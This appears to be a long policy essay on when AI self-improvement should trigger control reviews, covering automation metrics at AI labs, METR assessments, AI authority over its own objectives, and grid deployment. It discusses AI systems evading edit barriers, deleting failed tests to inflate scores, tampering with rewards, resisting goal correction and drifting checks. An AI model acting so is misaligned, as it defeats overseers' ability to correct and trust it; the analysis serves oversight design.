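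*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes two versions of Level 5, the top level of the scale. In the "structural" version, successors inherit and reuse the changed improvement process. The "effective" version also requires independent tests showing that the successors are better for the same budget. Even at Level 5, people can still set the objectives and veto releases. A Level 2 system could have less supervision than a Level 5 system, so the levels wouldn't work as a trigger without a separate condition about human review.

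The level numbers also mean different things on different scales. In the rubric used for ZGCM-1, Level 5 means that AI also chooses the research objectives. On the scale for physical systems that the robot experiment used, it means that an independent evaluator has verified the recursive gain. Huxiu proposes five regulatory tiers, of which the fourth covers AI that does most of the research and the fifth covers full recursive self-improvement. A law that mentioned only "Level 5" could refer to any of these three scales.

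The leading American companies use thresholds based on how much research AI could replace or accelerate. The Rundown AI compared the versions in force in September 2026:

| Company | Threshold for automated AI research |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | Fully automated AI research and development; one sign is that new model generations keep arriving in a fifth of the time that equivalent work took in 2024 |
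| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI research automation sharply accelerates development |
| Google DeepMind, framework 3.1 | AI could fully automate a Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost |

OpenAI also has a lower "High" level, for a model that helps every researcher about as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. All three companies set their top thresholds close to full automation. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had included a much lower threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

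These definitions concern ability and speed, and barely address whether anyone examines the successors. A company could let AI systems select and train their successors while the systems were still too expensive or too narrow to replace its whole staff, and none of the replacement tests would apply. Conversely, models might be able to do all of a company's research while people still examine every version. The company thresholds are therefore useful alongside a trigger based on authority, but should not replace it.

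Some of the signs would also come late. OpenAI's framework gives the example of a model generation that takes four weeks instead of twenty, and the faster pace has to last for several months. After three months at that pace, the company would already have built about three generations. OpenAI's other sign, a research agent better than any human scientist, is supposed to give earlier warning. For the replacement tests, a company also can't easily observe whether AI could replace its entire research staff while the staff are still at work. Anthropic acknowledges that its threshold has been hard to apply.

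## Measuring how far AI research is automated

A company reaches the successor trigger, as defined in the last section, when AI systems choose the changes, make them and keep the result without anyone examining it. The best evidence would be the company's records of who holds which permissions and who approved each version, but outsiders rarely see those. Companies instead publish figures for how much of the work AI does and how fast the work is going. Most of these figures come from Anthropic, and none measures the trigger directly.

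### Code written by AI

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared software, according to a figure the company published in June. Anthropic put the share in the low single digits before it launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Together, the two numbers imply that engineers now write 1.6 times as much code without Claude (a fifth of eight times the old output) as they did before they had it, which is almost certainly false. Anthropic explains that the lines not credited to Claude include automatically generated code and that its tracking has gaps, so Claude's real share is probably higher. It also thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

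Code can pass its tests and still be poor. According to METR's *Notes*, in March 2026 maintainers of several software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Merged code has met a higher standard than passing tests, though Anthropic's human reviewers are struggling to keep up with the volume.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more research results from an eightfold increase in code. The estimate assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. A standard economic formula then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research. Others at METR disagree. If every project needed a fixed amount of other work per line of code, code output could not have more than doubled, however fast Claude wrote it. Because output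 rose eightfold, either researchers have found ways to replace other work with code, as Kwa assumes, or much of the extra code is worth less than the old code. One reader of Kwa's post described the second possibility as testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

The share of code also doesn't show who examines new models, which is what the successor trigger depends on.

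### Research led by AI

In September, Anthropic tried to count research tasks instead of lines of code. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90%.

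A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy).

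An obvious weakness is that a model judges how much its own model family contributes. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check the figures. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. If many tasks were just below the "leads" level in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all up to it at once. Over 90% of the work is already at the "collaborates" level or higher, so another modest improvement could produce another large jump.

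The average also doesn't show which tasks AI has taken over. Suppose a laboratory has a hundred equally weighted tasks, one of which is deciding which version of a model to keep. If AI leads the other 99, the index is 99%, but the laboratory may still not have met the successor trigger. It may have met the trigger at an index of just 1% if that decision is the only task AI leads.

Anthropic's oversight figures are also relevant to the trigger, because they suggest that people now do little of the routine checking of the company's agents. In August, an automated monitor checked over a billion of the agents' decisions before they took effect, and blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors review what agents have already done. They flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a human reviewer. These checks cover the agents' everyday actions, and people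 may well examine every new model separately.

OpenAI has published figures on how much it uses AI, including an elevenfold rise in agent workdays per researcher. Unless the company adjusts this figure for results, ten agents that spend a day on a dead end count as much as ten that find something. In July 2026 it also said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is hard to interpret without the starting share, since the rise could be from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

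### Researchers' own estimates

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

There are good reasons to discount such answers. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced open-source programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. METR (2026) reports that the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, although the programmers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, and METR believes that programmers probably do work faster with them now. But its attempt to repeat the experiment produced only very weak evidence, because it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which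 changed who took part, and because it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

Even an honest and accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up work can fail to measure how much value it adds, because people use AI for extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth their time. METR (2026) therefore separated gains in speed from gains in value in a later survey. At Anthropic, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Claude did not save Anthropic four years of work, because no company would have assigned an engineer to the task for that long.

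Anthropic has already used a staff survey of this kind as evidence in a safety decision. In its February 2026 risk report, it concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found in a review published in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor and people are bad at answering such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Probably the most serious gap was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

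METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests had since shown that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of that evidence was also private, so most readers could not have found these problems.

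### Length of task completed

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached 90 minutes a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that.

METR's time horizon measures what a model can do without relying on anyone's opinion, and it uses a unit that people understand. But it requires the model to succeed only half the time. If a project consists of four tasks in a row, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the whole project succeeds about 6% of the time. The tasks are also well defined and easy to check, unlike much research, and METR has been running out of hard ones. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that Opus 4.6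 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left its upper limit unclear and made it difficult to tell whether an apparent acceleration was real. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, proposes replacing OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement with the time horizon. Its main complaint is that OpenAI certifies itself. According to the system card released with GPT-5.5, outside organisations tested the model's biological abilities (SecureBio and the US government's AI testing centre) and its cyber abilities. Self-improvement was the only category in OpenAI's framework that no outsider had evaluated. The post adds that OpenAI doesn't define a "generation" of models precisely enough for anyone to show that generations are arriving five times as fast.

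The proposed rule would halt development when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. In the post's forecast, time horizons double every three and a half months and pass this threshold in about two years.

The demand for an outside evaluator is well justified, especially because the company has the most to lose if the threshold is met. The two-month figure is less convincing. Two months of working time is about 350 hours, over twenty times the longest horizon METR could establish for Mythos Preview. Before anyone could apply the rule, someone would have to build a large set of tasks that take people months and pay skilled people to do them. A shorter horizon would be easier to measure, and reaching it could trigger a review instead of a halt.

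### Pace of benchmark gains

If AI is speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster. The rate of improvement is a better measure than lines of code because it concerns results, but models can also improve faster for other reasons. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, but reasoning models seemed to be the cause. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recounts that when Mythos Preview gained more than eight months' worth of progress in two months, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to AI.

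METR has made the most thorough attempt to separate the causes. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The results appeared in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

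METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest list of the figures:

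| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

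Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, a figure it calls substantially uncertain, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase is due to AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. With the estimate of 1.4, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.3 times the old rate.

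Readers can't check much of this for themselves because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose what kinds of evidence were missing. METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even without the means to challenge it, the public is much better off with the judgement of a careful organisation like METR than with Anthropic's alone, as Anthropic's own August risk report shows.

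In that report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's policy uses a doubling as the threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its best estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

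In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

These people mostly agree about the facts. They disagree about how sure one has to be, which the rule should have settled beforehand. METR's interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so a trigger that fires when a doubling is plausible would already have fired. If the trigger fires when the best estimate reaches 2, the result depends on whether METR's 1.9 is close enough. A trigger that requires the whole interval to be above 2 would need a best estimate of about 2.5, if the relative error stayed the same. By then the company would have been moving at more than double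 speed for some time. For a rule that only starts a review, plausibility seems the right standard.

### Doing research and judging it

All these measures work best for tasks with a clear score, which are also the tasks AI systems are strongest at. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

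In another trial that April, agents built on Claude worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

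Choosing what to work on is a different skill, and Anthropic reports large gaps in performance when Claude has to choose goals. One of the company's tests of research judgement probably understates the gap, because Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. It asked models what they would do next at each one. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model the previous November. On 127 other moments, when the human's choice was already good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

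AI systems can now carry out and even design many of the experiments, but they still seem worse than people at deciding which research is worth doing. This is a reason to expect people to keep choosing the direction of research for a while. But it offers limited protection against the successor trigger, because keeping whichever version scores highest on a test takes no such judgment, and a company could already automate that decision.

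### When the feedback sustains itself

How much a missed trigger matters depends partly on whether better models speed up research enough to keep progress accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out the condition. Their paper, which METR supported and which first appeared in July, calls an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. This happens when

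a × b × c > 1

Here a is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. The second factor, b, is how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research effort, and c is how strongly better algorithms raise the index. The paper takes a to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and c to be about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if b is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make research about 15% more productive.

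For a small example, suppose that a company needs six months to double its algorithmic efficiency. With c at 6.5, the doubling raises its models by 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. With a at 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research effort, since the easy improvements have gone. Assume also that twice the effort takes half the time, and keep the staff and the chips fixed:

| Gain in research productivity per point | First doubling | Second | Third |
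| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9% | 6 months | 8.1 months | 11 months |
| About 15% (break-even) | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 20% | 6 months | 5.3 months | 4.6 months |

At 9%, the better models make researchers about 1.5 times as productive, but the next doubling is twice as hard, so progress slows. At 20%, they make researchers about 2.3 times as productive, which more than offsets the added difficulty, so progress speeds up.

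The paper roughly estimates the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. Fourfold is probably too high, so the true average is probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining.

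However, an average can hide a rising trend, and they think the gain per point has been growing. If it rose steadily from zero and averaged 9%, the latest points would be worth about 18%, already past the break-even line. If staff became only twice as productive, the average would be about 4% and the latest points would be worth about 9%. The available data aren't enough to tell which case is right.

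METR's November finding doesn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic's pace could double while its staff and computing power were growing, then slow down if they stopped growing. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In the economic model, such an extrapolation could fail for several reasons. Experiments need chips, and having ideas faster doesn't produce more chips. AI may also speed up only some parts of the work, such as making code run faster, where the possible gains are limited. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Progress might then speed up briefly and slow down again. On the other hand, the simple condition leaves out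 the extra chips a company can buy when better models bring in more revenue.

In a METR (2026) note on the paper, two of its authors write that they don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain number is b, which only the companies can measure well. The paper asks them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Monthly compute reports, proposed in California, could supply part of the spending data.

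## Authority to change one's own objectives

AI systems could do nearly all of a laboratory's research and still work towards an objective that the laboratory's staff had set. People can also let AI systems set the objective. A trigger for that step could require a control review before anyone allows an AI system to change its own objective, or its successor's, without a person approving the change.

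Ordinary planning doesn't meet this condition. An agent told to fix a bug sets itself smaller goals, such as finding the faulty line, but these end with the task and don't change the original instruction. Choosing a research question, which OpenAI wants its automated researcher to do by 2028, doesn't meet it either, as long as people still decide what counts as a good answer.

### Ability, permission and act

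A company might keep a coding agent's standing instructions in a text file. If the agent has a tool for editing files, it is able to change its instructions, but it has permission only if the company lets it use the tool on that file. Permission doesn't determine whether the agent has ever changed the file, since it could have permission for years without using it, or find a way around the block and edit the file without permission.

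Permission to change its own objectives is a better trigger for review than an agent's ability to change them or the change itself, because reviewers can see permission beforehand in the access settings, as they can with the authority to select successors. Almost any agent that can write files could rewrite some of its own instructions, so a trigger based on ability would cover too many agents. A trigger based on the act would fire only after the objective had changed, and might not fire at all if the agent also kept the logs.

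*Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) similarly distinguishes, for ordinary software, between executing a decision and having the authority to change how the system makes it. A learned program that manages a computer's short-term storage may decide thousands of times a second what to delete, yet have no authority to adjust its own rules. Tan grades systems by how much they have authority to change, from settings to code to the design of the whole system, and would leave the system's purpose to people at every grade. But Tan treats the choice of what to measure, such as average delay or the worst delays, as part of the system's design rather than its purpose. A rule that reserved only the "purpose" for people could therefore let an AI system choose its own measure of success.

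A trigger based on permission misses any system that changes its objective without permission. In a 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro warned that a capable system would treat barriers to changing itself as problems to solve. If it couldn't edit its own code, it might build another program to do what it was forbidden to do. That is a reason to also monitor for unauthorised changes and test whether the barriers hold.

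The trigger can also miss permission that nobody meant to give. An agent may be able to edit its instructions only because no one thought to lock the file. "Permission" should therefore mean what the access controls allow, regardless of the company's written policy.

### What counts as an objective

People express the objectives of present systems in several places. Written instructions are the easiest to read and change. During reinforcement learning, the objective is the reward, which comes from a program or another model that scores each attempt. Changing the reward changes the weights of the next model the company trains. The tests people use to decide which version to keep are also an objective, even if no model ever sees them.

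Stored memory is harder to classify. Many agents keep notes between tasks, and most of these are facts, such as where a project keeps its files. But a note that the user cares more about speed than testing will influence every later task, much like an instruction. The trigger should cover such notes, whatever the file is called.

A system may also have learned aims that differ from all of these. No one grants permission for them and no access record lists them, so only testing the system's behaviour or examining the model's internals could reveal them.

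### How deep a change goes

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, sorts changes into four regimes according to the deepest thing that changes:

| Regime | What changes | Example in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | Nothing lasting | A program that follows a fixed table of rules |
| Local | Low-level rules, such as a model's weights | Ordinary training, if the training software counts as part of the system |
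| Structural | The way the system learns or controls itself | A system that searches for a better design for its own network |
| Evaluative | The standard by which the system judges changes | "No uncontroversial current example" |

Only the evaluative regime clearly meets the trigger. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, belongs in the structural regime because people outside the system set the criteria for selecting new versions. Koch treats the evaluative regime as a research hypothesis, not an established ability of people or machines.

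The number of cases depends partly on what counts as part of the system. Koch doesn't count a company's engineers changing a model's reward as self-modification, because the change comes from outside the model. If the "system" included the engineers, every new reward would be a self-modification and the trigger would be useless. But if the boundary is too narrow, a company could have one agent rewrite another agent's reward and truthfully report that neither had changed its own objective. A better rule would treat all the AI systems in the process as one system and exclude the people.

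Koch also asks how to judge a new standard. A judgment based on the old standard is only as good as that standard, and anyone who uses a different one has to identify it and explain why it should apply. A control review is one practical answer, because people can judge the proposed objective by criteria that the AI system can't alter.

### Would a system change its own goal?

Omohundro argued that a capable system would usually not change its own goal. A goal-directed system chooses the actions it expects to serve its current goal. Changing that goal would change all its later actions, which would then probably do little to serve the original one. In his example, an arsonist might persuade an agent that loves books to burn them. The agent would then be working against its original goal, so it has reason to resist the change beforehand.

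Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the claim that AI systems will protect their goals from change. A goal might refer to itself, as when a system wants its stored goal to have a particular value. A system short of storage might delete parts of its goal that it never expected to need. A system might also adopt a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and show this to its rivals to make its threats believable.

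Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized the argument and found that it works only for agents that evaluate the future in a certain way. They describe an agent whose utility function (the rule that assigns a value to each outcome) rewards it for winning at chess. A bug in the text interface lets the agent submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens.

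Suppose that a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. With its original goal the agent wins 60% of its games, and after the change it would win only 5%, because it would no longer matter how it played. Each game also counts for 10% less than the one before. A steady average of r per game is then worth

r + 0.9r + 0.9²r + … = r / (1 − 0.9) = 10r

The agent's choice depends on how it values its two options:

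| How the agent judges the future | Keep the goal | Set utility to 1 | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By its present goal, foreseeing that it will play worse | 6 | 0.5 | Keeps the goal |
| By whichever goal it will have then | 6 | 10 | Changes the goal |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing any effect on its play | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. An agent that judges outcomes by its future goal does best by giving itself the easiest goal possible. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to enjoy its reward, and could be hard to stop. An agent that expects changes to itself to have no effect may damage itself by accident, because it can't tell a harmful change from no change.

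If an agent judges by its present goal, foresees the consequences and starts with the best available plan, any change it makes to itself will be harmless by the standard of its original goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues showed that the result also holds when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

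The proof assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Today's language models don't choose actions by maximising an explicit utility function, so the theorems are more useful for showing designers what can go wrong than for predicting what a given model will do.

An agent that protects its goal will also resist when its designers discover that they specified the goal badly and try to correct it. If its goal is supposed to change as it learns what people want, it has a reason to stop learning. Reviewers want a system that does not change its own objective but lets authorised people change it, and the theorem establishes only the first of these properties.

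Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that by abandoning a goal, an agent doesn't fail to pursue any goal it has, because the abandoned goal is no longer its own. One reply is that the agent decides while it still has the old goal, so a system that selects actions by their expected effect on that goal would reject the change. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards keeping its desires, even if those desires are chosen at random. This bias is somewhat reassuring, but a company couldn't rely on it as a safeguard when deciding what an AI system may edit.

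### Salib's case against self-improvement

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that a system with reason to protect its goals may also have reason not to build a better version of itself. Salib, a law professor, writes of AIs "fearing" things, but means only that goal-directed systems would act as if they feared them.

Salib begins with the usual reasons to think advanced AI is dangerous to people: a very capable system can have almost any goal, most goals give it a reason to seek resources and avoid being shut down, and nobody knows how to reliably give it the right goal. These reasons apply equally to an AI system deciding whether to build a more capable one. Suppose a system that makes paper clips builds a better one and gives it the same reward. If the reward counts only the paper clips each system makes itself, the new system is a stronger competitor for the same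 steel.

Giving the original and improved systems the same reward doesn't solve the problem, because systems can learn aims that differ from their reward. Salib cites an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. An improved system could similarly learn an aim that the original would reject.

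Salib next considers the order in which AI systems will gain three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. He thinks recognising the danger is easiest, since most people can follow the argument, while few can improve the best AI systems and nobody has solved alignment. A system that gained these abilities in order of difficulty would understand the risk before it could build a successor, and would then wait to build one until it could align it. Salib therefore predicts that AI progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide.

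Competition might still push individual systems to improve themselves. Finally, Salib argues that AIs may find it easier than people to agree not to, because they could show one another their code and there might be only a few of them at first.

The best reply came from commenters on a shorter version of the essay on the Alignment Forum, who argued that an AI system can improve without putting a new system in charge. It could use faster processors, run more copies of itself, gain a more accurate picture of the world, or train narrow models as tools. These steps might make it far more capable without putting its goals at much risk. Salib answered that the safer steps are less likely to transform a system's abilities, and that even a large increase in speed might change its goals. His answer seems hasty, because many modest steps can add up to a large gain, and the system could check its goals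 after each one.

Salib's prediction is also about what AIs would do if they could choose. For now, the AI systems that do research at companies such as Anthropic follow people's instructions. Salib concedes in a footnote that people might use narrow systems that are unaware of their own goals to improve AI, and calls this a serious danger. That is closer to what companies are doing now, although their models are not narrow. So even if Salib is right about AIs that act for themselves, people can still give an AI system authority to change its own objectives and instruct it to use that authority.

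### Rewards, principles, notes and drift

AI systems already write reward programs. In 2023, researchers at Nvidia and several universities presented Eureka, in which GPT-4's reward programs for simulated robots beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. People had fixed the final measure of success for each task, and Eureka used it to choose among the programs. The trigger wouldn't apply, because GPT-4 couldn't change that measure and a bad reward program would score badly on it.

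The trigger would also apply if the model could change the final measure used to judge its successor. Pu and colleagues warn that higher scores might then reflect only the new measure. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tests. If it removes 22 of the tests it failed, its pass rate rises to about 90% even though it has not improved. Some of those tests may really have been faulty, so a person should review the list.

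A model that comments on draft principles for its own training has influence but no authority if people decide what to accept, and reviews triggered by its every comment would be false alarms. Its advice may still be biased, because by Omohundro's reasoning a system that protects its goals would favour principles that preserve them. A company could guard against this by recording which passages the model proposed and asking people who haven't seen its suggestions to write their own version. If staff accept whatever the model drafts, it has authority in practice and the trigger should apply.

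The wording of the principles is also only part of the objective. In a training method that Anthropic described in 2022, a model compares answers with written principles, and its preferences supply the reward. The reward therefore depends on how the model interprets the principles, even if people wrote every word. Replacing the grading model can change the objective while the text stays the same, so a company should require a person to approve the grader as well as the text.

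Agents that edit their standing instructions would cause the most false alarms, because they may make many edits a day and most are harmless. A company could let the agent edit a file of working notes but not a separate file of goals and limits. This would help, but the harmful instruction in the Hyperagents experiment, to skip a website's identity check, could easily have passed for a working note. Any lasting note that switches off a check should need approval, whichever file it is in.

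Slow drift is harder to catch because there may be no single decision to review. Koch notes that a system's standard can change through interactions with its environment without anyone explicitly choosing the change. Pu and colleagues report that accumulated experience can weaken a system's safety even when nobody intends harm.

For example, an agent might be allowed to adjust how strict its quality checks are, with a review required for any change of more than 5%. If it relaxes the checks by 2% a month, no single change triggers a review, but after two years the checks are about 38% weaker (0.98^24 ≈ 0.62). Measuring each change from the last version that people reviewed would trigger a review in the third month, when the total reaches about 6%. This works for numerical settings, but for written instructions a reviewer would have to compare the current text with the last approved one at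 fixed intervals, and perhaps run both versions on the same tasks to see whether the agent behaves differently.

### What laws and company policies cover

Under the main rules for frontier AI, a model's permission to change its own objectives does not trigger a review. The compute thresholds in law and the companies' thresholds for automated research apply regardless of who sets a model's objective. California's SB 53 also requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, but that report comes only after the model has acted.

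Some European provisions come closer to addressing this authority. The AI Act lets officials consider a model's autonomy and the tools it can use when deciding whether a model below the compute threshold has systemic risk. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models lists harmful resistance to goal modification among the tendencies that developers should consider. That tendency concerns whether people can change a model's goals, which a control review would also need to examine, but not whether the model is allowed to change its own goals.

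The Beijing red line calls for explicit human approval only when a system copies or improves itself, and a change of objective isn't necessarily an improvement. The red line is a statement by scientists, so it doesn't bind any company.

The closest legal model is probably the AI Act's treatment of high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring, medicine and infrastructure. A provider must reassess such a system after a "substantial modification", which includes a change to its intended purpose. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider can describe the expected changes in the original assessment, and those changes don't require a new one. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts similar plans for medical devices that use AI.

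A trigger for self-set objectives could use this arrangement. A developer would list in advance which objectives an AI system may adjust and how far, and letting the system go beyond the list would require a control review. The agent that tidies its own notes would then not need a review. The wording would have to cover more than "intended purpose", though, because an objective can change while the purpose stays the same. For example, a system that allocates hospital beds could switch from minimising waiting times to minimising costs without changing its purpose.

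## Use in critical infrastructure

A trigger based on deployment setting applies whatever the model's size, and depends on what the system is connected to and what it is allowed to do. A tiny model that decides how much spare generating capacity to keep ready could cause a blackout, while a very large one that writes the electricity company's press releases almost certainly couldn't.

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure endangers life or the working of society, such as power, water, transport and communications. Computers control much of it, opening valves and switching circuits, so a software error can have physical effects that restoring a backup can't undo. Failures can also spread. When a power line fails, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power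 this way after alarm software in an Ohio control room stopped working without the operators noticing. The software wasn't AI and was used only to warn people.

### Context, affordances and permissions

In a report on loss of control for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) propose judging an AI system by its deployment context, affordances and permissions. They chose these because researchers disagree about which abilities, and at what level, would let a system escape human control. An operator can examine all three without settling that question.

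An AI system's deployment context is the environment it is used in and what it is used for. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and is likely to spread because of complexity or a lack of time to respond. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army is in the same environment as one that helps select targets, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. A system's affordances are the connections and resources through which it can affect the world, and its permissions are what it is authorised to do with them.

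Their own worked example is an email assistant, but the same questions suit an AI that schedules a regional power grid. Each day it decides which power stations will run tomorrow and how much each will produce, so that supply meets expected demand at a low cost. The context is clearly high-stakes, because a bad schedule can cut off hospitals and operators may have only minutes to correct it. A reviewer would then go through the connections one by one:

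| Connection | Does scheduling need it? | Suitable permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weather, demand and power-station data | Yes | Read only |
| Link for sending schedules to power stations | Only if the AI issues schedules itself | Send schedules within limits that engineers have set |
| Minimum spare capacity | Yes, as a fixed number | Read, but not change |
| Switches that disconnect lines or customers | No | None, so leave them unconnected |
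| Open internet | No, if staff supply the weather data another way | None |

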